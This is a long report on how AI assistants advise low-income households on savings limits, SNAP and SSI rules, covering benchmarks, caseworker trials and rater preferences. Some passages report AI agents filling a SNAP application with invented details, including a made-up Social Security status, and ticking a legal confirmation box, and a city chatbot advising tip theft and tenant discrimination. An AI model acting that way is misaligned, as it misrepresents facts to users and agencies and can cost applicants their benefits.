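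The woman could also safely spend the money on car repairs, because SSI doesn't count one vehicle. But if she gave the money to her sister, she could lose up to 36 months of payments.

The right answer would change if Congress raised the $2,000 limit far enough. The limit has not gone up since 1989, although the maximum payment rises with prices and the Social Security Administration will raise it to $1,029 in January 2027. Justice in Aging, an advocacy group, describes bills in Congress that would raise the limit to $10,000 for an individual. At that level, this woman could safely follow the three-month rule.

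The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, has its own savings limit. USDA's *SNAP* (2026) gives it as $3,000 for most households and $4,750 for those with a member who is disabled or at least 60. However, states run the program under federal rules, and the Food Research & Action Center (2026) reports that 43 states and the District of Columbia use an option called broad-based categorical eligibility, which lets them relax the limits on income and savings. So $4,200 in the bank may not disqualify most SNAP households. The federal government has been preparing to abolish the option, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP's "Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility" Supports Working Families* estimates that about 6 million people would probably lose their food assistance if it did.

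### Earning more, and paying for help

Following advice to work more hours usually leaves a household better off, but by less than the extra wages. SNAP excludes 20 per cent of earnings when it counts income (Missouri Department of Social Services, *1115.000.00 Income*) and reduces the benefit by 30 cents for each dollar counted. An extra $100 in wages therefore reduces the benefit by $24.

Many households with high housing costs lose more. Under Oregon Department of Human Services rules, a household can deduct the part of its housing costs that exceeds half of its income after other deductions. When income after other deductions rises by $80, this deduction falls by $40, so counted income rises by $120.

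| For $100 of extra earnings | No housing deduction, or already at its cap | Housing deduction below the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings that count | $80 | $80 |
| Fall in housing deduction | $0 | $40 |
| SNAP benefit lost | $24 | $36 |
| Payroll tax | $7.65 | $7.65 |
| Amount the household keeps | $68.35 | $56.35 |

The housing deduction is capped for most households, at $769 a month in most of the country since October 2026. A household whose housing costs are well above the cap gets the same deduction after a small rise in pay, so it loses only $24 in SNAP benefits for each extra $100 it earns. Molin (2026), writing for a site that calculates SNAP benefits, arrives at the same range of 24 to 36 per cent.

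A worker earning $15 an hour who loses the higher amount keeps $8.45 of each extra hour's pay, before bus fares. Someone who receives both SSI and SNAP keeps about 29 to 33 cents of each extra dollar, because SSI benefits alone fall by 50 cents. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Includes Earnings Incentives* notes that SNAP recipients almost always end up with more money when their earnings rise modestly.

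The exception is a rise in income that puts a household over SNAP's limit and ends the benefit altogether. In an example from the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), a family of four whose annual earnings go up from $41,500 to $42,200 loses $3,600 a year in food assistance and ends up $2,900 worse off. That raise would no longer end their benefit, because the federal limit for a family of four has been $3,575 a month, or $42,900 a year, since October 2026.

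States that use the option can set the limit as high as twice the poverty level. An assistant would need the family's state of residence and the current limit to work out what the raise was worth. A raise that costs the family money this year may still be worth taking if it leads to better-paid work.

The value of consulting a professional depends on the sum at stake. If an adviser charges $200 for a 50 per cent chance of saving the client a $75 late fee, the consultation is worth only about $38. For a client with $200,000 invested, advice that cuts fund charges by half a percentage point saves $1,000 a year. A poor household would usually do better with a free service, such as a caseworker or a nonprofit credit counsellor, so an assistant should mention these options.

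DeepMind took caution much further with a rule against Sparrow giving financial advice. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* that they consulted an in-house legal expert on such rules. The rule made an exception for general questions about investment, which was most useful to people with money to invest.

### What assistants recommend

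*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far. The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI and request advice on spending and investing. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a smaller model converted each answer into dollar amounts. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed such advice every year from age 22, through pay changes, job losses, and good and bad years for investments.

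Emergency funds and other ready cash came up in 84 per cent of the answers, although only 6 per cent of respondents had mentioned them. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas more than a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that.

Choukhmane and colleagues count this as an improvement, and for most people it probably is. But $10,000 is five times the asset limit for Supplemental Security Income (SSI). The simulation's government benefits are unemployment pay and retirement pensions, neither of which requires low savings. The simulated people also can't borrow, so the method does not test advice about which debt to pay first or whether to take out a payday loan. The survey also had too few of the lowest earners.

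When someone mentioned financial hardship, GPT-5.2 recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower. For a household with $30,000 a year after tax, that is $250 a month less to put aside. This is evidence that assistants take need into account when they recommend saving, but the adjustment depends on the user mentioning the hardship. Descriptions of people's finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third gave any dollar amount.

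The advice after a job loss was worse. The simulated people's income fell by about half, and the model's advice implied cutting spending by a similar proportion, even when they had plenty of savings to use as an emergency fund.

A more structured request, which listed all of the person's finances and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning, reduced the problem. But when the researchers added only the financial details to people's own requests, the cut in spending was nearly the same as without them, so missing facts explain little of this failure. The model could give better advice when asked in expert terms, which few ordinary users would know to do.

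Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra produced similar patterns. The answers also varied by chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues submitted the same request to GPT-5.2 five times, the recommended spending typically varied by about $3,220 a year (the median standard deviation), or nearly $270 a month, which is more than many poor households have to spare.

The advice also depends on which assistant a user asks. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a test in which researchers asked several chatbots how large an emergency fund three fictional people needed. Claude recommended $37,500 for all three, about $10,000 more than the average for the other chatbots. The researchers did not consider this advice necessarily wrong, but a user who asks only one assistant would not know that another would set a much lower target.

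An assistant may also guess how much money someone has. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) analysed 31,734 answers that GPT-4o gave to invented people in India. When comparable men and women made the same request, the answers implied that the men started with 60.1 per cent more resources. Advice based on an overestimate could leave someone without enough cash for the month.

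### Cases of people at risk

Researchers at the University of Canberra used harder cases in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026). They put five scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity and ran each one five times. The researchers describe three of the scenarios in an article republished by Stuff, a South African website.

One was a 22-year-old graduate who wanted to save for a home deposit while living costs were rising. The assistants explained how to save but did not consider how those costs would make saving harder, or how it would affect the graduate's current standard of living. Another was a single parent on a modest income whose cousin had recommended cryptocurrency. The assistants advised caution, but ChatGPT also explained in detail how to invest and suggested cryptocurrencies for beginners.

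In the most telling case, a pregnant woman planning her maternity leave had said that her partner did not share money with her, yet ChatGPT and Perplexity assumed that he would help with household expenses after the birth. A budget based on his contribution could leave her unable to pay the rent. Better information about the user would not have been enough, because the assistants already had the crucial fact and did not use it.

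The study is weaker evidence on the other cases. The researchers removed exact incomes from the requests to avoid biasing the answers, so an assistant could not work out how much the graduate could afford to save. They judged the answers by close reading and did not compare them with human advisers' answers to the same cases. They found that Perplexity referred people to professionals most often and gave the least detail, which leaves a single parent who can't afford a professional with almost no answer.

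An older test, described by Gies College of Business (2024), covered more kinds of trouble. The finance researchers Schlosky and Karadas gave ChatGPT 21 cases, including medical bills, gambling and debt consolidation, and received six or seven concrete steps for each. In a follow-up quoted by Harbourfront Technologies (2025), GPT-4o gave more detail and alternatives than its predecessor, but it still tended to generalise, overlooked clients' goals and made mistakes in retirement calculations. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so those mistakes may now be less common. Overlooking clients' goals is closer to what Kempermann and colleagues found when they gave a judge the user's circumstances.

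### What happens when people act on the advice

The best evidence comes from small businesses in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs, some of whom were randomly given access to an AI business adviser. The adviser ran on GPT-4, a model from March 2023 that newer models have long since surpassed.

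On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenues and profits, but results differed between businesses that had been doing well before the trial and those that had not. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in a journal, reports that the weaker businesses did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while the stronger ones may have done over 15 per cent better.

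Otis and colleagues found no sign that the two groups asked different questions or received different advice. The groups differed in which suggestions they put into practice. A rater grading a list of suggestions can't see which one the owner will choose, so a list could deserve a high score from rich and poor raters alike and still lead a struggling owner to the wrong step.

A lack of spare money may be part of the reason, although the trial does not establish this. If the adviser suggests buying extra stock and the goods don't sell, an owner with savings can absorb the loss, but one without savings may be unable to pay the supplier. Stronger owners may also have better judgement about what will work.

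The trial is only indirect evidence about household advice, because a struggling business owner is not necessarily poor, and running a shop involves more open-ended choices than paying an electricity bill. The figures for each group are also less certain than the average, because each comes from only part of the sample. A current model would probably make fewer bad suggestions, but it might not help an owner choose among the good ones unless it explained which of them required spare cash.

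People's willingness to follow AI advice seems to depend on the decision. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 employed South Koreans with workplace pensions divided an imaginary balance among 11 products, then received either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final choices. If one recommendation had been for 80 per cent in shares and the other for 20 per cent, the two groups' final holdings in shares would have differed by about 22 percentage points.

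Four in five participants changed their allocation, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. This is some reason to doubt that a brief warning will protect people for whom a recommendation is unsuitable. However, the money was imaginary and the participants had secure jobs.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT, another person or nobody, then decided how much of a real £97 prize they would keep if they won it and how much they would give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed their decisions. People may be more easily swayed on technical subjects, such as pensions or benefit rules, than on how generous to be. Few users know enough about benefit rules to check an answer themselves.

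### Compared with having no adviser

Bad advice from an assistant should be compared with what the user would otherwise have done. Choukhmane and colleagues cite surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and Britain report using AI for financial guidance. That is possibly more than consult a human adviser. They also cite evidence that human advisers are often expensive and sometimes give poor advice, have conflicts of interest or break the rules.

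Many advisers charge in a way that makes poor clients unprofitable. An adviser who takes 1 per cent of a client's investments each year earns $5,000 from someone with $500,000 and $5 from someone with $500. The Financial Health Network, an American nonprofit, says that advisers are not always available when people need them and that underserved groups often expect them to be biased. According to Personal Finance (2026), a South African publication, many people there believe that financial advice is only for the wealthy. Others may be too embarrassed to ask a person. An AI assistant is free to try, answers at any hour and can explain what a default notice means.

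These are good reasons to want assistants to work well for poor households, but they don't show that any advice is better than none. Suppose a good answer saves a household $50. A bad one costs it $100 if it has savings and $300 if it doesn't, because it then misses a rent payment and owes late fees. A household with savings gains on average from following the advice if fewer than one answer in three is bad. A household without savings, which has the fewest alternatives, needs a more reliable assistant, because it gains only if fewer than one answer in seven is bad.

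The Kenyan trial tested this argument directly by comparing entrepreneurs who had the AI adviser with others who did not, and the weaker businesses seem to have done better without it. A single trial of an old model is too little evidence to conclude that poor people should avoid AI advice, but it does show that free access alone does not count as a benefit.

The case for using an assistant is strongest where a mistake does little harm or the user can easily spot it, such as adding up the cost of a loan or drafting a letter that asks a landlord for another week. But even drafting has risks. In an interview reported in *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa* (Wagiet, 2026), the head of the country's financial ombud scheme said that many complaints consumers had written with AI refer to information that looks factual but is wrong or invented. She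 did not say how many complaints failed as a result, but a person with a genuine grievance against a lender could waste weeks defending a rule that does not exist.

When a decision depends on a benefit rule, the realistic alternative to an AI assistant is often a free caseworker or benefits counsellor rather than a paid financial planner. Caseworkers and counsellors can be hard to reach, and an assistant could help people make better use of a meeting by listing the documents to bring and the questions to ask. The woman on SSI could arrive knowing to ask about ABLE accounts before she saves another $96.

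## How accurate are AI tools on public benefits?

In the most detailed test of SNAP questions, the best model covers about three quarters of the points experts look for. Caseworkers also make many mistakes, and accurate AI suggestions help them a great deal. Some AI errors concern rules that a state has recently changed or does not publish, and using different raters would not have prevented those.

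### A test of SNAP questions

The testing company Vals AI built *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) with funding from the Center for Civic Futures, which pays for experiments with technology in public services. The test has 459 questions covering every US state, Guam and the Virgin Islands. One is whether a one-time bonus at work affects eligibility in Indiana. SNAP experts validated a rubric for each question, with about six criteria per rubric and 2,931 in all. Vals AI runs the models on 230 randomly chosen questions.

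In the standard version of the test, the model can search the web and talk with a client, played by GPT-5.5. The client starts with a short question and gives more details as the conversation goes on. Claude Opus 4.7 then grades the answers against the rubric.

To check this AI judge, Vals AI compared its grades with those of SNAP experts on 124 criteria, and the grades matched on 80.6 per cent. The judge failed the model on 15 criteria where the experts passed it, and passed it on seven where they failed it, so the published scores may be a few points too low. But the check covered just 20 answers, and the published counts of agreements and disagreements add up to 122, not 124.

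As of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90 and a model called Wonder Full with 73.75. Gemini 4 Argon scored 69.76. Newer models do not always score higher. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63, about ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic made four of the top five models and the AI judge. AI judges sometimes give higher scores to models from their own developer, although a rubric leaves less room for this than an overall rating would.

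These scores measure the share of criteria met, not the share of questions answered correctly. In June, Vals AI wrote that the first version's top score of 71.7 per cent meant people would still get incorrect answers nearly 30 per cent of the time, but the score doesn't measure that. An answer can miss a criterion by leaving out a useful warning, or meet five criteria out of six and still be wrong about whether the person is eligible. If every criterion had an independent 77 per cent chance of being met, an answer with six criteria would meet them all only about 21 per cent of the time. Failures probably cluster in the harder questions, so the real share of complete answers is likely to be higher.

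Vals AI published a sample conversation in which a model gave safe advice but received a low score. The client asked how long unused benefits stay on the payment card after a Missouri household stops being eligible. Federal rules let a state remove them either 274 days after the card was last used or 274 days after each deposit. The rubric gives credit for knowing that Missouri uses the second method. The model replied that it could not find out because the state's policy memos are behind a password. It advised the client to spend everything by late January 2027, which would avoid losing any benefits under either method. The conversation met three of the five criteria, or 60 per cent.

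### What conversation and web search add

Vals AI also tested models without web search, without conversation, and without either. It did this for both versions of the test, and the results differ greatly. The table gives averages for the 12 models that appear in both versions.

| What the model could do | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply once, no search | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Reply once, with search | 48.0% | 32.7% |
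| Hold a conversation, no search | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Hold a conversation, with search | 55.0% | 58.4% |

Without search, conversation raised scores by 7.6 points in version 1 of the test and 24.5 in version 1.1. The models were the same, so the difference must come almost entirely from changes to the test, which Vals AI does not explain. About three quarters of the increase is due to lower scores for single replies, and the rest to higher scores in conversation. Perhaps the opening questions in version 1 included more of the client's circumstances, leaving less to learn through conversation. Whatever the reason, the size of the gain depends heavily on how little the model knows at the start.

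Vals AI attributes the gain to models asking questions as a caseworker would. In the Missouri sample, however, the model asks no questions, while the client asks which method Missouri uses, what counts as using the card and how notice of removal will arrive. GPT-5.5 played this client, and its notes also listed what a good answer should contain, including the notice period and Missouri's 274-day rule, so it may have steered the model towards the criteria. A real person who did not know that benefits can expire would be unlikely to ask about the notice period. If the other conversations are similar, the test overstates how much ordinary users gain from a longer chat.

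Web search added 4 to 7 points to scores on average. Models that searched more did not reliably score higher. In version 1.1, Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and met 56.6 per cent of the criteria, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and met 68.1 per cent. Two of the 12 models did slightly worse with search than without it.

An AI assistant can give a wrong answer about benefits even when it finds the official web page and repeats it accurately. *SNAP Outreach for Veterans*, published in October 2026 by GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that the Department of Agriculture's page on SNAP eligibility was out of date. The page was wrong about whether veterans who don't meet work requirements can receive benefits for only a limited time.

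### Local procedure, recent law and interacting rules

The SNAP experts who examined the results for Vals AI identified three kinds of question that are hard for models. The first is about local procedure, such as how to replace a lost card or reschedule a missed interview. The answer may depend on what one office does, and agencies often don't publish that information. A household that misses a step can lose its benefits. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, one applicant in three is turned down for failing to get through the process rather than for being ineligible.

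The scores only weakly support this pattern. In version 1.1, models met about 60 per cent of the criteria on questions about payment cards and interviews, slightly more than their overall average. They also did almost as well in states where counties run the program as in states that run it centrally, with medians of 57.9 and 59.9 per cent. The experts may still be right about particular questions, since a topic average mixes local details with rules that are the same everywhere.

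Recent changes in the law are another source of error. A federal law of July 2025 tightened SNAP's work requirements and made many immigrants ineligible. Models met 51.7 per cent of the criteria on questions about citizenship and immigration status, compared with 59.6 per cent on work requirements. Vals AI suspects that people have written far more about the work requirements, so newer models had more text to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but the test set has only six questions about immigration status.

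The third pattern the experts found is that accuracy falls when several rules interact. To work out a benefit for a self-employed parent who shares a home with relatives, a model must decide who belongs to the household, which income counts and which costs to deduct. A mistake at any step makes the result wrong. Models met about 55 per cent of the criteria on household composition and on income, two of the largest topics, and 66 per cent on savings and other resources.

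Giving a model every rule would not prevent all of these failures, but it might prevent most of them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight models received the text of the law and an applicant's details. On the English-language requirement for British citizenship, which people can meet in any of several ways, all the frontier models tested were right every time, while a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, was right 48.8 per cent of the time. The paper is mainly about harder problems, in which exceptions have their own exceptions.

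Vals AI's results suggest that better models raise accuracy, although Vals AI itself concludes that the obstacle is access to information and that better models alone won't help. Claude Fable 5, the best model in June, scores 70.4 per cent on version 1.1, and by October Claude Opus 5 had beaten it by more than six points on the same questions. Scores on the October list range from 41 to 77 per cent, even though all the models could search the same web. Publishing local rules would also help.

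### What happens when a caseworker gets the answer

Vals AI advises states to steer people away from general-purpose assistants, but it did not put its questions to human advisers, so its scores cannot show whether people would get better answers elsewhere. A trial in Los Angeles provides that comparison, though with different questions. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, based on mistakes that state agencies often make. Two specialists in auditing SNAP cases confirmed each answer.

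The trial used 89 of these questions. Between May and July 2025, 125 nonprofit caseworkers, with an average of four years' experience, each answered 45 of them without looking anything up. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 per cent.

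The unaided caseworkers answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with the 20 to 25 per cent expected from guessing. That is low for experienced people, but the questions were designed to be hard, and caseworkers at nonprofits have to know a dozen or more programs. Caseworkers averaged 57 per cent with the least accurate suggestions (53 to 73 per cent correct) and 76 per cent with the most accurate (96 to 100 per cent correct), which was 27 points higher than the unaided caseworkers.

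Wrong suggestions did serious damage. For 35 of the questions, Gosciak and colleagues could compare caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how often a chatbot would have to be right for its help to outweigh its harm, if every mistake matters equally.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Accuracy needed to break even |
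|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On hard questions, almost any chatbot would help, because caseworkers knew little about the answers and wrong suggestions could do little harm. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raises accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by 45, so a chatbot that is right three times in four would make caseworkers less accurate. The finding on easy questions is less certain than the others, because only four of the 35 questions were easy. A real chatbot built by the company Nava, which inspired the trial, answered 85 per cent of the trial's multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76 per cent when the same questions were open-ended.

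Caseworkers could hardly tell good suggestions from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of 0.04 with its true accuracy. They also ignored much good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65 per cent correctly. Gosciak and colleagues consider ignoring correct suggestions a bigger problem than following wrong ones, provided that chatbots keep improving.

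The trial probably makes the chatbots look more helpful than they are, because the researchers chose the most helpful correct suggestions and nobody had to work out how to phrase a question. It may also understate how well caseworkers would do at work, because the researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestions and the caseworkers couldn't consult a manual or a colleague. More than a third of the caseworkers failed a question checking whether they were paying attention, which Gosciak and colleagues think may reflect the competing demands of the job.

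### When the rules are on one website

The British government publishes most of its guidance on one site, GOV.UK, so a model's errors about that guidance are harder to blame on missing information. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 22,066 question-and-answer pairs from 2,781 of the site's pages, on subjects from benefits to business tax. They tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500.

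The test breaks each answer into separate claims, and a small AI judge decides which of them the expected answer supports. Precision is the share of the model's claims that have support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the expected answer has ten facts and a model makes 12 claims, nine of them supported, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its score is about 0.82. But an answer that repeats one correct fact ten times would have perfect precision and recall, because recall counts supported claims rather than the different facts they cover.

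Without example answers to imitate, the models' average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Their median scores were higher, from 0.86 to 0.96, because most answers were good and a minority were very bad. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81. The models almost never declined to answer, and Kimi K2, which did so most often, declined 1.4 per cent of questions.

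The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation that led the work, published examples of the mistakes. One model wrongly told someone raising an orphaned child that they could claim Guardian's Allowance only if they were the guardian of a child who had died. Another told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, where it isn't. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) examines a similar error in the United States, where a model gives one state's figure for another. The institute's examples came from fairly small models, and larger ones may avoid these particular mistakes.

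A narrower tool can do well on published guidance. The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, runs on Claude and draws only on GOV.UK. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its accuracy rose from 76 to 90 per cent during development, as judged by subject experts and automated tools. Many of the remaining inaccurate answers were right about only part of the question. The team also let the chatbot ask users to clarify ambiguous questions, and it now answers 88 per cent of questions within its scope. If 90 per cent of those answers are accurate, about 79 per cent of questions within its scope get an accurate answer.

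The government measured its own chatbot, and the result covers all kinds of questions, not only those about benefits. The chatbot can't see anyone's records, although some people in the trials wanted an adviser who could. It launched in May 2026 in the GOV.UK app, which had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*).

### A question about savings, and agents that fill in forms

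*AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* tracks how AI answers to one common question changed over time. In August and September 2025, Propel, a company that makes technology for people on SNAP, asked 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" GPT-3.5 answered that the money might make the person ineligible because the program limits savings. Most states had removed those limits for most applicants, so the answer could have discouraged many eligible people from applying.

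The best of the newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, explained that the answer depends on the state and correctly listed the 13 states that still had a limit. Some added that Nebraska's limit was $25,000, so $10,000 would not rule anyone out there. This is progress on a rule that many websites describe wrongly. But it is only one question, and Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models tested, also helped to analyse the answers.

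GPT-5's good answer could also go out of date. Its statement that most states "don't care about your savings" would become harmful advice if the federal government abolished the option that lets states relax the limits on savings.

Propel has also tested agents, AI systems that can operate a web browser for the user. In the trial described in *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork filled in online applications in California and Florida for an invented woman with no income and $5,000 in the bank. Nobody submitted the forms. Both agents found the right website and program, and Claude detected that the balance on a bank statement differed from the one on the form.

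But both agents also entered false or unconfirmed information. The woman's phone number had too many digits, and both cut it to the first ten. When the form asked for her Social Security number, which Propel had not supplied, ChatGPT wrote that she did not have one and Claude wrote that she had applied for one. Both ticked a box to confirm that she had read a legal statement. Neither agent finished the form within an hour without help.

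Propel calls this an exploratory test, and the agents have probably improved since. Inventing answers is a different kind of failure from getting a savings limit wrong, because the agents didn't need to know anything about SNAP to avoid it. They could have asked the woman or left the field blank.

### Tools that governments use

A public agency's own tool can be unreliable too. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 on Microsoft's technology. Reporters who tested it in 2024 found that it told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, as VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot* (2026) recounts.

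The chatbot stayed online for more than a year after those findings. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, announced that month that he would end it to help close a budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable", according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000, and that on 30 January the city had not set a date for taking it down. VICE later described it as discontinued.

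A program that calculates the answer is an alternative to a chatbot that predicts it. Researchers at Georgetown University tested whether AI could help write such programs from policy documents. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) describes four experiments on SNAP and Medicaid rules in seven states. The researchers had models answer general questions about eligibility, summarise official documents, fill in a template of rules with each state's figures, and write code to decide who qualifies.

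The models did best when the policy was simple and the instructions detailed. For complex rules, they needed documents from outside their training and people to check the results. The chatbots tested on general questions gave answers of mixed quality, often with unjustified confidence. All of this work used models from 2024 and early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well current models write code. Even so, once experts have checked a program, it applies the rule the same way every time and needs updating only when the rule changes.

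Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have also paid for AI tools that look for likely errors in SNAP cases. Nationally, 10.62 per cent of SNAP payments were wrong in the 2025 fiscal year, counting overpayments and underpayments. Most states with error rates of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to pay 5 to 15 per cent of the cost of benefits, so they have a strong reason to find mistakes. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that some states are introducing chatbots for questions about Medicaid, and that Florida has budgeted for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility.

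The effect on households depends on what a state does after a tool flags a case. Suppose ten cases in every 100 contain an error, and a tool flags eight of them along with nine of the 90 correct cases. More than half of the flagged households would then have no error in their case. If an official just checks the sums, these households may never notice. If the state stops payment until they send more documents, some will go without food money because of the tool's mistake. Axios describes an older algorithm in Arkansas that cut home care for thousands of disabled and elderly people. For more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked.

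### Which errors could a different rater have prevented?

Vals AI does not report how many failures come from missing rules and how many from poor judgement, so any split between the two is partly guesswork. But we can still ask what a judge would have needed to catch each known error.

| Error | What a judge would need | Would a different rater help? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent invents an answer about a Social Security number | The user's message and the form | Only a more careful one |
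| An assistant suggests that $10,000 in savings rules someone out of SNAP | A list of states' current limits | Perhaps, if the rater has claimed SNAP with savings |
| An assistant offers a grant in Scotland that isn't available there | The official page and the user's location | Perhaps, if the rater knows the Scottish rules |
| A model makes a mistake when several income rules interact | The rules, the household's figures and time to calculate | Yes, a trained specialist |
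| A model does not know how Missouri removes unused benefits | An internal state memo | Only one with inside knowledge |
| A model gives an immigration rule that has since changed | The law on the day the user asks | No, if the change came after the rating |

Financial insecurity is not the deciding factor in any of these cases. It could help a rater with the savings question, though experience of one state's rules can mislead a rater about another's. Experience of the benefits system is more useful than a low income, but it isn't enough by itself. The Los Angeles caseworkers had plenty of experience and still approved many wrong suggestions. A developer could give raters the current rules and time to read them, and could also hire the kind of auditors who checked the answers for that trial.

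Even perfect ratings would not keep a model up to date. SNAP's limits change every October, and a model trained in the summer can learn only the old ones. To give current figures, an assistant has to look them up, and states have to publish them where it can find them.

Raters have more influence over what an assistant does when it can't find the rule. The Missouri model's answer flagged the state's method as unknown and gave a date that was safe under both possible methods. A rater in a hurry might prefer a rival answer that confidently picked the wrong method, because it sounds more complete. Someone who had once lost benefits by trusting a confident answer might choose the cautious one. Nobody has tested this, but raters could choose between the answers without inside knowledge of Missouri's rules, by judging which mistake would harm the client less.

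## Can people short of time and attention use the answers they get?

A correct answer is little help to someone who stops reading before the part that matters. AI judges often favour longer answers, but the evidence that human raters do too is weaker. Putting the most useful step first is probably better than shortening everything, because shorter answers can be less accurate.

### Eight hundred words about one deadline

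The Missouri conversation that Vals AI published starts with the client's one-sentence question about how long unused SNAP benefits last after eligibility ends. The model's first reply is about 1,100 words, including nearly 300 words of sources. The table shows how long the reply takes to read at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults reading English.

| Part of the reply | Words by the end of it | Reading time so far | Tells the client to spend each deposit within nine months? |
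|---|---|---|---|
| "Short answer" | 120 | 30 seconds | Yes, in the last sentence |
| Two methods for removing benefits, and exceptions | 380 | 1 min 35 s | No |
| A recent change in federal advice | 510 | 2 min 5 s | Yes |
| Notes on Missouri | 710 | 3 min | No |
| "Bottom line" | 810 | 3 min 25 s | Yes |
| Sources | 1,100 | 4 min 35 s | No |

The one instruction the client can use comes about 110 words in, so someone who reads only the "Short answer" will see it within half a minute, but only after reading that the deadline depends on which of two methods Missouri uses. The "Bottom line" is also confusing, because it gives nine months as the maximum, then adds that under one method the money lasts indefinitely if the client keeps using the card.

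A much shorter reply, which takes about seven seconds to read, could have been: "The money stays on your card. Spend each deposit within nine months of the day it arrived, because the state may then remove whatever is left."

The client then asked several more questions and said they could not call during business hours. The second reply, roughly 1,400 words long, works out useful expiry dates for two deposits but also gives conflicting office hours from three sources. The advice to spend everything by late January comes more than 500 words in. Reading both replies, excluding the first one's sources, would take about nine minutes.

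GPT-5.5, playing the client, called the first reply "super helpful", but a real parent on a 15-minute break might have given up on a reply that long. This is one conversation, and other replies in the test may be shorter.

The test's scoring does not penalise length. If the five criteria for this question match the notes given to GPT-5.5, they reward details such as the notice period and a warning about theft, and the seven-second reply would fail most of them. Training on such a rubric could encourage a model to add more detail. But Vals AI found that models that wrote more did not reliably score higher. MiniMax-M3 scored only four points below Claude Opus 4.8 with about half as much output.

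### Do judges prefer longer answers?

Human raters seem to favour longer answers only slightly. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 of the preference comparisons that Anthropic published. The chosen answers averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130, a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. The longer answers may also have contained more useful information, so this difference does not prove that raters like length itself.

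In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pad answers with redundant words, so that they could separate length from content. Reward models and AI judges chose the padded version 60.1 per cent of the time. The researchers also used this method to test lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with a reward model's choices (0.36).

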